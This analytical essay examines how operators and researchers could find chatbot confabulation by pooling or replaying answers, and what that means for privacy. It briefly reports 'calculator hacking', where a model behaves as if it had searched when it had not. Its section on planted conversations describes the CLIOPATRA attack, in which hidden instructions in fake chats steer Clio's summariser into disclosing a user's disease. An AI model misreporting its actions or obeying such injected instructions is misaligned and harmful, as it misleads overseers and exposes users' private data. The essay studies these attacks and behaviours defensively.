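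A digital signature could still prove that a transcript is genuine after its link stops working. The company would use a secret key to compute a code from the transcript, and anyone could check the code with a matching public key. Changing a single character would make the check fail. The signature would have to cover the whole conversation, because otherwise a user could tell the chatbot to reply "1952" and present only the reply. It should also cover the time, the model version and whether the chatbot used stored notes or personal instructions, which the company could record without revealing what the notes contain.

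Users can also obtain proof without the company's help, though this is more complicated. A browser and a website share the secret keys that encrypt their connection, so a user could use them to fake a convincing record. Protocols such as TLSNotary prevent this by splitting the browser's keys between the user and an independent notary. The notary certifies the encrypted data without being able to read it, and the user can later reveal selected parts. The proof is worthless if the user and the notary conspire, and volunteers have to install extra software. In the Instacart test, more than half of the volunteers failed to return usable data even though they only had to take screenshots.

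Signatures and notaries do not stop people from asking repeatedly and submitting their favourite answer. Organisers of a coordinated test can reduce this risk by having volunteers ask during a supervised session and collecting every answer. They could then use share links for most answers and reserve cryptographic proof for rare ones that replay may not reproduce. Proof is especially valuable if a company may delete an answer or change the model soon afterwards, as happened with Grok's posts about Hitler.

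## What operators can do with their logs

The company that runs a chatbot already has the conversations in its logs, so it could look for contradictions without recruiting volunteers, who have to find one another, agree on questions and prove what the chatbot told them. The company also knows which model wrote each answer and whether that model used stored notes or searched the web, so it could often tell whether chance or context caused a contradiction.

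Such a search would have five steps:

1. **Group the questions.** "Tell me about the history of Hawaii" and "What is the history of Hawaii?" belong together, an example from *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025).
2. **Extract the claims.** A language model splits each answer into short statements that make sense on their own, such as "The bridge opened in 1931", and leaves out refusals and matters of taste.
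3. **Compare the claims.** Within each group, a model looks for pairs that cannot both be true.
4. **Rank the groups.** Those in which the most people have probably received a wrong answer come first.
5. **Check the top groups.** Experts look up the right answer, and the company decides whether to correct the chatbot or make it abstain.

The ranking has to account for both how much the answers disagree and how many users asked the question. If n users asked a question and the most common answer has share p, at least n(1 − p) of them got a wrong answer. For popular questions, though, most of that count may come from sorting errors. The last column of the table subtracts the number of errors expected if the sorting model wrongly separates 2% of answers.

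| Question | Users | Share of the most common answer | Minimum wrong answers | After allowing for sorting errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A film star's birthday | 10,000 | 98% | 200 | 0 |
| The year a bridge opened | 400 | 40% | 240 | 232 |
| Whether two drugs interact | 30 | 60% | 12 | 11 |

Without the correction, the birthday question would rank almost as high as the bridge question, even though the chatbot may have given everyone the same date. The drug question ranks well below the bridge question on numbers alone, so an operator would also want to weight questions by how much harm a wrong answer could do.

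### Existing analysis of logs

Anthropic has built something close to the grouping step. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that finds patterns in conversations without requiring staff to read them. A language model answers the same question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. The system turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The standard k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into clusters, and a language model gives each cluster a title and summary. Processing 100,000 conversations costs an estimated $48.81.

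Clio's clusters are much too broad for comparing answers. One covers explanations of cancer immunology research and treatments, a subject on which users could ask thousands of different questions. In a test with 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the right broad category 94% of the time, but this doesn't show that it could match individual questions. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) reports that Clio also discards small clusters to protect privacy, for example those with fewer than 50 chats. That would remove the obscure questions on which a model is most likely to confabulate.

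For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and can trace results to individual accounts. Clio found a large cluster of conversations from many accounts asking for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they exposed a network of automated accounts. Anthropic also compared two safety measures on each cluster and investigated the clusters where they disagreed. It found that its filters often missed translations of sexual content. Ranking questions by how much their answers disagree would work similarly.

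OpenAI has analysed its logs on a similar scale. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, used language models to classify about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. The researchers never saw the messages, according to the HBS AI Institute. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* adds that some queries ran in a secure environment that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. OpenAI now publishes regular updates on usage, including *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*. These studies show what people use ChatGPT for, not whether its answers are right.

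### Error rates on real traffic

OpenAI does measure factual errors, and publishes some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI gave error rates on real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing turned on:

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with at least one major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
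| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The thinking version of GPT-5 made far fewer errors than o3 while giving nearly as many correct claims, so it did not improve simply by saying less. OpenAI split answers into claims and judged each one to produce these figures, so it has already built a version of the extraction step.

More recent cards report on a different set of conversations, in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI measures how often a new model makes any error and how often it repeats the one the user flagged. The second figure could be misleading on its own, because a model that is still guessing may invent something else instead of repeating the flagged error. OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged ones significantly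 less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial further improvement on both measures.

OpenAI cautions that error rates are much higher in these conversations than in ordinary use. The set also contains only errors that somebody noticed, and operators could find others by searching for contradictions.

The largest published exercise of this kind is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message and had a model that OpenAI was about to release write the next answer. Another model graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers compared the predicted rates with those in real traffic.

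Two of the categories sound like confabulation. In real traffic, GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 answers and concealed uncertainty in 247. Both rates are far below the 4.8% of GPT-5 answers that contained a major error. The models and methods differ, but the definitions probably explain much of the gap. An answer counts as fabricated only if the model's written reasoning indicates that the information is not true. If a model guesses a date without any sign of doubt in its reasoning, the answer would not count.

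Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports in these publications that it compared the answers different users received to the same question, though either company may do so privately. Williams and colleagues came close, because they also had GPT-5.4 answer again at points in logged conversations where it had written the original answer. This produced pairs of answers from the same model in the same context, which a two-answer test requires. But they used the new answers to compare overall rates of misbehaviour, and did not report how often the two answers in a pair contradicted each other.

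### How often users repeat each other's questions

An operator can compare users' answers only if at least two people have asked the same thing. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from semantic caching, a way to save computation by storing answers and reusing them when a new question has nearly the same meaning. The hit rate is the share of questions for which the cache finds a match. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) gives these figures for a working system:

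| Category | Share of traffic | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 35% | 55% |
| Programming documentation | 25% | 45% |
| Conversational chat | 15% | 12% |
| Financial data | 10% | 8% |
| Legal questions | 8% | 10% |
| Medical questions | 4% | 6% |
| Other specialised subjects | 3% | 7% |

The average hit rate over all traffic is about 34%, but programming accounts for most of it. Outside programming, the average is just under 10%. Comparing answers is least useful for programming, where repetition is most common, because two programs can look completely different and both work.

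A hit rate understates how many questions have a partner, because it includes the second and later people to ask a question but not the first. If every repeated question came from exactly two people, a 10% hit rate would mean that 20% of questions had a partner. If each came from many people, the share would be barely above 10%. The share is therefore between 10% and 20% if the cache keeps everything and matches questions correctly. Caches usually delete old entries, so months of logs would contain more matches than the cache found.

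Some matching questions in the logs may come from one person asking twice. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* cites research in which about 31% of queries resembled earlier ones, but that research concerned caches for individual users. *MeanCache* (2024) assumes a similar figure, 30%, for a test, based on older studies of web services.

Even if only a small percentage of questions match earlier ones, a popular chatbot can have many matches. ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025, and 24% of use was to seek information, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. That is about 600 million information-seeking messages a day. If 10% of them matched an earlier question, there would be about 60 million matches a day.

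Many of those matches would be false. *KGCache* (2026) points out that similar embeddings don't establish that two questions have the same intent. For example, "When did the bridge open?" and "When did the bridge close?" differ by only one word. *MeanCache* describes a test with 1,000 queries, 300 of them repeats, in which GPTCache, an existing system, returned the answer to a different question 233 times, and *MeanCache*'s own system did so 89 times. Even if both systems had found all 300 genuine repeats, 44% of GPTCache's matches and 23% of *MeanCache*'s would have been wrong.

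When an operator pools answers, a false match between questions can create a contradiction where none exists, while a missed match only loses a chance to compare answers. The operator should therefore use embeddings to find candidate pairs and a language model to confirm that both questions in each pair must have the same answer. The model also needs the earlier messages in each conversation to interpret questions such as "When did it open?"

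### Searching for contradictions in bulk

Operators could check more answers if they compared individual claims instead of matching whole questions. For example, an answer about a city's history may say when its bridge opened, and that date can contradict the one given to someone who asked only about the bridge.

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) applies this approach to Wikipedia. Earlier research had mostly looked for inconsistencies between two sentences or within one document. The paper's system, CLAIRE, looks for claims that conflict with information anywhere else in Wikipedia, and a browser extension shows the possible conflicts to readers. The paper also introduces WIKICOLLIDE, a set of inconsistencies from the English Wikipedia that others can use to test their own systems.

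A chatbot's logs contain too many claims to compare every pair. At seven claims per answer, a million answers contain 7 million claims, which form about 24.5 trillion pairs. Using a search step to find the ten most similar claims for each one would reduce this to 70 million comparisons. If each comparison cost as much as processing a whole conversation with Clio, about a twentieth of a cent, the total would be about $34,000. Comparing claims only within groups of matching questions would cost much less.

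Accuracy is a bigger problem than cost, because real contradictions are probably rare among the pairs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs truly conflict, and the comparing model detects 90% of these but also flags 2% of the compatible pairs. It will flag 90 real contradictions and 198 false ones, so fewer than a third of its flags will be right. Checking the flagged pairs again with the same error rates would leave 81 real contradictions and about four false ones if the two checks made independent mistakes, but two runs of the same model would not.

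A chatbot's correct answers can depend on where and when somebody asks, a problem Wikipedia mostly avoids because it is supposed to be correct for all its readers at once. Operators therefore need to attach a date and, where it matters, a place to each claim to compare answers fairly.

### Pooling or replay

An operator can also replay one person's conversation by having the model answer the last message again. This takes more compute per answer than using answers already in the logs, because the model has to write a new one, but it works for questions that only one person has asked. It also keeps the context the same, so any contradiction between the answers is due to chance.

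Replay would probably expose far more errors than pooling. The two-answer test by Kalai and colleagues and the business hypotheses of Cicek and colleagues suggest that repeated answers vary enough to reveal between 30% and 67% of errors. If only 10% to 20% of questions have a match, pooling can expose between 3% (0.10 × 0.30) and 13% (0.20 × 0.67) of all errors. Even that range is probably too high, because popular questions account for most of the matches but few of the errors.

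Pooling also shows what the chatbot told people, which replaying conversations can't recover once the company has changed the model. It reveals contradictions that come from context and that replaying each conversation would miss, such as those from a chatbot that agrees with every user's guess. And because pooling counts how many people received each answer, it indicates which errors are most urgent.

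Even an operator's replay does not fully reproduce the original conditions. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would fabricate facts in 127 of every 100,000 answers, but the actual figure was 322. They also predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test system and the live one, not from changes in what users asked. OpenAI has since improved the test system, and in the GPT-5.6 card, replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations gave rates that typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.5.

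An operator could both replay a random sample of conversations to estimate how often the chatbot guesses and pool its logs to find widespread contradictions. For each contradiction near the top of the ranking, it could then replay several of the original conversations to see whether the answers differed by chance or because of the context.

### What outsiders can see

Researchers outside the companies have two well-known public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes WildChat as a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. People got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting the collectors publish their conversations without identifying details. Neither collection represents ordinary use very well. Tamkin and colleagues found many requests for image-generation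 prompts in WildChat, while LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations that deliberately tested what models could do.

A million conversations should contain many repeated questions, but also many uninteresting repetitions. About 3% of the WildChat conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled consisted of a single greeting. At that rate, the whole collection would contain some 30,000 such conversations, which form about 450 million matching pairs with nothing to contradict. Any real contradictions would also come from models that are now long out of date.

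The collections are more useful as a source of questions for replay. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write the final answer in about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared misbehaviour rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic. For the GPT-5 models they highlight, the WildChat rates were on average within about a factor of three of the real ones. The WildChat rates were much worse predictors for six categories that they associate with longer tasks and tool use. These include fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, the two closest to confabulation. Outsiders who replay the questions through an API also miss the effects of stored notes and of the chatbot's own instructions.

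European law may soon give researchers access to more recent data. The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot that the European Commission designated as a very large online search engine, as Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. There are now 28 designated services, and ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

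Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* quotes the Commission's view that the DSA could also cover large AI models that form part of a designated service. That would include Grok on X, but not a stand-alone chatbot such as Claude unless the Commission designates it too.

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two kinds of access to data, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Article 40(12) lets researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, obtain data that is publicly accessible on a service's interface. This is valuable for studying Grok's replies on X but of little use for ChatGPT, whose conversations are mostly private. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request other data to study systemic risks, such as those to elections and public health. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch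 is already using this route to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, but the chatbot also answers many questions without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not appear to separate the two functions. They argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a "related system" even if the designation covers only search. If that argument fails, researchers might get data on answers that draw on web pages but not on those that come from the model's training alone, which are likely to contain more confabulation.

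Researchers who ask OpenAI for contradictions may also find that it has conversations but no table of repeated questions with the number of users who received each answer. They would then have to persuade the company to produce one, or run their own software on the logs. They could run it in a secure environment like the one in the ChatGPT usage study, which lets researchers submit approved queries without seeing any messages.

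### Whether a company would publish the results

A company can use contradictions to improve its chatbot without disclosing them, and it has reasons to keep them private. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from releasing even ordinary usage data, because rivals could learn about their customers from it. A list of contradictions would be more damaging because each entry is proof of an error, and journalists or lawyers could quote it without having to establish which answer was true.

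The count would also be unfair to the most popular chatbot, because disagreements are more likely to appear when more users ask the same question. A better figure would be the chance that two random users who ask the same factual question get contradictory answers, since this does not grow with the number of users. Companies would still have to report how often their chatbots decline to answer. A company could also improve its score by training its chatbot to repeat the same guess to everyone, but publishing the error rate for a random sample of unanimous answers would expose this.

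OpenAI has shown that a company will sometimes publish unflattering numbers about its own traffic. Williams and colleagues registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 in advance, then reported that the predictions did no better overall than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model. They also reported that fabricated facts had risen from 268 to 322 per 100,000 answers. But OpenAI chose the categories, the graders and the conversations, and nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement on the same data.

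## How far privacy limits pooling

Anyone who compares two users' answers needs enough of each conversation to confirm that both asked the same thing. Those messages may also reveal who the users are and why they asked. The argument's sixth premise is that a company or researcher can pool answers without exposing the people who received them.

### What a transcript gives away

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) looked for personal disclosures in English conversations from the public WildChat collection. Commercial software detected names, organisations, email addresses or other personal information in more than 70% of the queries, even though WildChat's collectors had tried to remove such details. Almost 15% mentioned a sensitive subject that the software doesn't look for, such as drug use or sexual preferences. About half of the translation requests contained personal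 information, probably because people paste in whole letters and messages.

The 70% overstates how many users were identifiable, because many of the names came from stories and may be fictional, and the software sometimes mistook program code for web addresses. Tamkin and colleagues used a narrower test and found that about 10% of conversations with Claude could identify an individual, a small group or a specific organisation.

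Users also reveal things about other people. Mireshghallah and colleagues give examples, with names altered. One user pasted in a business message about the terms a named contact had accepted, and another supplied a student's marks when asking for a recommendation letter.

Deleting the names from a transcript doesn't make it anonymous. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) summarised the posts of 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News, removed direct identifiers and gave the summaries to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users were easier to find than most, since they had all linked to their LinkedIn profiles and the agent had information from their whole posting history.

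A single conversation can be enough to identify someone, though. Anthropic has published partly redacted interviews in which an AI asked 125 scientists about their work. Lermen and colleagues' agent tried to identify 33 of them and seems to have succeeded with nine, although the researchers had to judge the matches by hand. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) had earlier identified six of 24.

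Writing style is one of the clues that Lermen and colleagues' larger system extracts, along with interests, demographics and incidental remarks. A habit such as never using capital letters does not identify anyone by itself, but it can help distinguish between two candidates who otherwise match. Publishing only the chatbot's answers would hide the user's style, but an answer can still repeat what the user disclosed, such as one that begins "For a 47-year-old with lung cancer".

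### Shared conversations in search results

In July 2025, Fast Company found nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. Users had created the links themselves and ticked a box that made the chat discoverable, but some had probably meant only to send the conversation to a friend. OpenAI withdrew the option within days. In August, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok. Pressing Grok's share button put the conversation on a page that search engines could read, and xAI had not warned users of this. Some of the conversations contained medical questions, and at least one contained a password.

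Audits that collect share links carry the same risk. The risk is small in a coordinated test, where everyone asks the same harmless questions, and much larger in an everyday audit, where people submit their own conversations. Organisers can save a copy of each conversation and then ask the volunteer to delete the link immediately, but a search engine may already have found it.

### ChatGPT logs in court

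Users can also lose control of conversations they never shared. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The duty to keep new logs ended in late September. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations.

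District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. The court considered users' privacy adequately protected by the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting who could see the data.

In July 2026 the news organisations asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs and concealing tools that could search ChatGPT's outputs for the organisations' content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They also allege that OpenAI made the data it handed over unfit for analysis, according to Darth Sahara (2026), *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*, on the Russian technology site iXBT. In early November the news organisations were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide questions in the case without a trial, according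 to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

Whether or not that allegation is true, removing personal details can easily make data useless for finding contradictions. A program that deletes names and dates to protect users will also delete a stranger's birthday or the year a bridge opened, and those are the facts on which answers conflict. The case also gives operators a reason not to keep a permanent archive of matched conversations, since a court could order them to produce it. An operator could store only how many times each answer was given, but then nobody could later check whether the users had asked the same question.

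### Minimum group sizes

The simplest way to protect privacy in published results is to set a minimum group size and withhold any result that covers fewer users. Anthropic's Clio, for example, drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations. Anthropic explains that topics few people raise might be specific to individuals.

Those topics are also where a chatbot is most likely to make things up, since its training text seldom covers them. A question about a little-known person is both rare and personal, so removing it is justified. But the rule also removes harmless rare questions. Of the three examples in the ranking of logged questions, a minimum of 100 users would keep the ones about the film star's birthday (10,000 users) and the bridge (400 users). It would remove the question about whether two drugs interact, which only 30 people had asked, even though a wrong answer to that question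 could do the most harm.

The rule can hide answers as well as questions. If the bridge's 400 answers split 160, 120, 80 and 40, a minimum of 100 for each answer would remove the last two. Anyone who knows the total could still work out that 120 users were told something else. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the same effect in a cluster of 100 conversations. If 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, the remaining one must show high frustration. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

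The share of users who did not get the most common answer is often enough to detect confabulation. If a chatbot gave 400 users guesses at somebody's birthday that were spread over the whole year, no date would reach the minimum count for publication, and a table of answers would be blank. The operator could still publish that share, which would be close to 100%.

Minimum group sizes limit what a company releases but not what its own programs can compare, so they mainly restrict outsiders. For example, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. Claude answered the researchers' questions about every conversation, but the researchers received only cluster descriptions and counts.

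Sampling on that scale would remove most repeated questions before any minimum applied. If 400 people asked about the bridge among 100 million conversations, a random sample of 250,000 would contain, on average, one of them. Anthropic also reports that badly worded research questions can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. An outside researcher looking for contradictions would have no way to notice that two different questions had been wrongly matched.

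### Planted conversations

A minimum group size protects a user only if the other members of the group are real. Suppose someone suspects a colleague has asked a chatbot a certain rare question, and asks the same question from 99 fake accounts. If the minimum is 100 and nobody else has asked, the question will appear in the published table only if the colleague asked it too.

*CLIOPATRA* applies this idea to a local copy of Clio. The researchers mixed invented medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. They assumed an attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom and wanted to learn the disease. The attacker planted 49 conversations resembling the target's, one fewer than the minimum of 50, so Clio would publish the cluster only if the target's conversation joined it. The planted conversations also contained hidden instructions telling the model that writes the summaries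 to include the disease.

With Claude models running Clio, the attack found the right disease for 39% of the targets, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts alone. In a more cautious version, the attacker guessed only if a summary matched the target. This happened for 17% of the targets, and every guess was correct. Larger collections were safer. With 100,000 conversations, the cautious version worked on only 2% of the targets even when the attacker knew five symptoms, though every guess was still correct.

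Clio's final safeguard is a model that checks the summaries for private information. In this test, the attack extracted diseases from 163 clusters across four families of models, and the checking model rejected none of them. It gave more than half of them the best privacy rating, partly because age, gender and a common illness each seemed harmless on their own.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far more effort than the reward would justify. It publishes the period a study covers only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations, and any planted conversations would still have to be randomly sampled and pass human review. *CLIOPATRA* objects that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. Anthropic also had a team at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's published clusters.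 The team identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

The two tests don't contradict each other, because the Imperial team worked from finished results and could not plant anything. But larger minimums would remove even more of the rare questions and would not stop an attacker who can open enough accounts.

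### Adding noise to the counts

Differential privacy protects a user even if an attacker knows everyone else's data. It adds random noise to a result so that one person's presence makes little difference to what gets published. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition. For any two collections that differ by one record, and any set of possible results,

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

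The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller ε makes it stronger. At ε = 1, including the record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ, which can be zero.

Suppose each person contributes one answer, so adding or removing a person changes one count by one. A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, where values near zero are the most likely. At ε = 1, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The table shows the effect on three questions about the same bridge, using the whole-number version of this noise, as Liu and colleagues do.

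| Real split between 1931 and 1934 | Chance that 1934 shows a count of at least 1 | Chance that 1931 still has the higher count |
|---|---|---|
| 12–8 | over 99.9% | 96% |
| 2–1 | 73% | 64% |
| 3–0 | 27% | 92% |

Noise of one or two hardly affects a count of eight, so the 12–8 split is still visible. With the 2–1 split, someone who sees a count of one for 1934 can't tell whether a user received that answer or the noise produced the count.

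Publishing a separate count for every possible answer makes the problem worse. If the table covered 100 years in which the bridge might have opened, noise alone would give a count of at least one to about 27 of the years that nobody received as an answer. Listing only the years that somebody received would avoid this, but a year that only one person received would then reveal that person's answer. Operators can use a private selection method that leaves out most rare answers, but when a model is guessing, all of its answers may be rare, and the method would leave out most of them.

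Publishing a single number for each question works better. An operator could count the users who did not get the most common answer and add noise only to that count. One person can change the count by at most one, so the noise stays the same. If 20 users received 20 different birthdays, the true count is 19, and the published count would almost certainly be between 14 and 24.

The operator can also add up these numbers over many questions. Suppose 30,000 people ask 10,000 rare questions, with three people asking each one, and the answers split 2–1 on 3,000 of them. The total number of minority answers is 3,000, and the noise on that total still has a standard deviation of only 1.4. Differential privacy therefore lets the operator publish an accurate rate of disagreement for rare questions, but not a reliable list of the questions whose answers disagree.

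That calculation depends on each person contributing only one answer. If one person could contribute to 20 different counts, protecting all their answers together at ε = 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 28 on each count. That noise would hide the 12–8 split as well. Operators could avoid this by using only one answer from each person, but they would lose most of the data from their heaviest users.

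#### Urania

Urania, which Liu and colleagues developed at Google, applies differential privacy to a system like Clio. It first finds the cluster centres with a private version of the clustering algorithm. It then adds noise to the cluster sizes and drops clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model chooses up to five keywords from a list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the cluster's description from the most frequent keywords without seeing any conversation.

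An attacker therefore can't control what the final model writes by planting an instruction in a conversation. *CLIOPATRA* tested its attack on a version of Urania that used a list of diseases as the keywords, which made the attacker's task easier. At ε = 25, only 15% to 51% of the attacker's confident guesses were right, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50, 100% were right for one family of models. Both settings give very weak privacy by usual standards, since e²⁵ is about 72 billion, and a system at ε = 1 should resist the attack much better. But Urania as built protects individual conversations, so someone who asks about the same illness ten times gets less protection.

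Google has since used Urania on real conversations in which people asked its Nano Banana model to create or edit images, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). That analysis points out that evaluators preferred some of Urania's summaries to non-private ones. *CLIOPATRA*, citing the same work by Liu and colleagues, emphasises that Urania covers fewer topics and loses a lot of detail. Both can be true, since a summary can read well and still omit detail.

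Urania's descriptions would be too general to reveal contradictions, because keywords such as "bridge" and "history" don't include the year a user was told. *SHIP* (2026), which compares several private methods, notes that earlier work mostly publishes separate counts for each attribute. Such counts could show that many people asked about a bridge and that many answers contained "1931", but not whether these were the same conversations. Finding contradictions requires counts of each question-answer pair, and splitting the data that finely leaves fewer people in each count, so the counts are more easily obscured by the noise.

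### Consent and European law

A company can also ask users for permission. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), people on Claude's consumer plans can choose whether the company may use their conversations to improve its models, and it keeps the conversations of those who agree for up to five years. For the part of the pilot that studied Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic sampled only users who had agreed to this use.

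Requiring consent reduces the number of question pairs that can be compared more sharply than it reduces the number of users. If 30% of users agree, both people in a pair will have agreed only 9% of the time (0.3²). Users who agree may also ask different questions from those who refuse. People with an embarrassing medical question seem especially likely to refuse, so a consenting sample could miss the topics on which a made-up answer does the most damage.

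Users can also donate their data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, so a user can request their chat history and pass it to researchers. They can remove private conversations first, which protects them but makes the collection less representative. A full history also includes ordinary answers, which people rarely post as screenshots.

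Under the GDPR's purpose limitation principle, a company that collects personal data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. Looking for contradictions to correct a chatbot is close to the purpose for which users supplied their questions, but publishing their conversations is not. The GDPR treats scientific research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose if suitable safeguards are in place, but the company still needs a legal basis for the work, such as consent or a legitimate interest that users' rights don't override. Health data, religious beliefs and details of a person's sex life receive stronger protection, and using them generally requires explicit consent or a specific exemption.

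A user can't consent on behalf of other people mentioned in the conversation, such as the student whose marks appeared in the recommendation letter. The GDPR normally requires whoever obtains such data to inform the people concerned, although research can be exempt if this would take disproportionate effort. The simplest solution is to keep only questions about public facts and discard those about private individuals. This protects those individuals from exposure but makes it harder to find false claims that chatbots invent about them. For example, according to a complaint that the privacy group noyb filed in 2025, ChatGPT told a Norwegian man that he had murdered two of his children.

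Truly anonymous data falls outside the GDPR. Anthropic's appendix summarises three criteria for anonymity from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board: nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to information held elsewhere, or infer anything specific about an individual. A transcript will rarely meet all three, given how well AI agents can now identify people. A count of how many users were given each date for a bridge probably would meet them, if enough people asked.

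### Sending only the question

Replay avoids much of the privacy problem because it needs only one person's question. A program on the user's device could turn a long conversation into a short question, such as "When did [name of bridge] open?", worded neutrally to hide the user's style. If the user approved the question, a researcher would put it to ten fresh instances of the chatbot and compare the answers.

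Removing personal details automatically is unreliable. In *CLIOPATRA*'s tests, the small Claude model that summarised conversations for Clio left the person's gender in 53% of the summaries and the disease in 49%, despite instructions to leave out identifying information. A one-line question has less room for such details, and the user can catch those that remain. But a few questions are revealing however carefully the user words them, such as one about a lawsuit that only a handful of people know about.

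Removing personal details from a question can also change the correct answer. Two drugs may be safe together for most people but not for someone with kidney disease. If a user with the disease asks about them and the program removes that detail, ten matching replies that the drugs are safe would be falsely reassuring. The program should therefore keep details that affect the answer, even if they are sensitive, and let the user decide whether to send them.

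Like other replays by outsiders, this one would miss errors caused by the user's context. It also would not show the original answer unless the user sent it. For factual questions, the user could add a short claim from the answer, such as "The bridge opened in 1931", without revealing much more about themselves. Researchers could then count how often fresh instances contradict that claim.

| | Pooling transcripts | Pooling counts | Replaying a cleaned question |
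|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders receive | Whole conversations | How many users got each answer | One question, perhaps with one claim |
| Main privacy risk | Identification of the user or people they mention | Small groups and planted conversations | Details left in the question |
| Works for a question that one person asked | No | No | Yes |
| Can detect effects of the user's context | Yes | Only if the counts record the context | No |

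Users who don't want to share even the question could have their own device ask the chatbot twice in temporary chats, compare the answers and report only whether they conflicted. An auditor who collected these reports would learn how often the chatbot contradicts itself, including on rare and private subjects, but not which answers need correcting.
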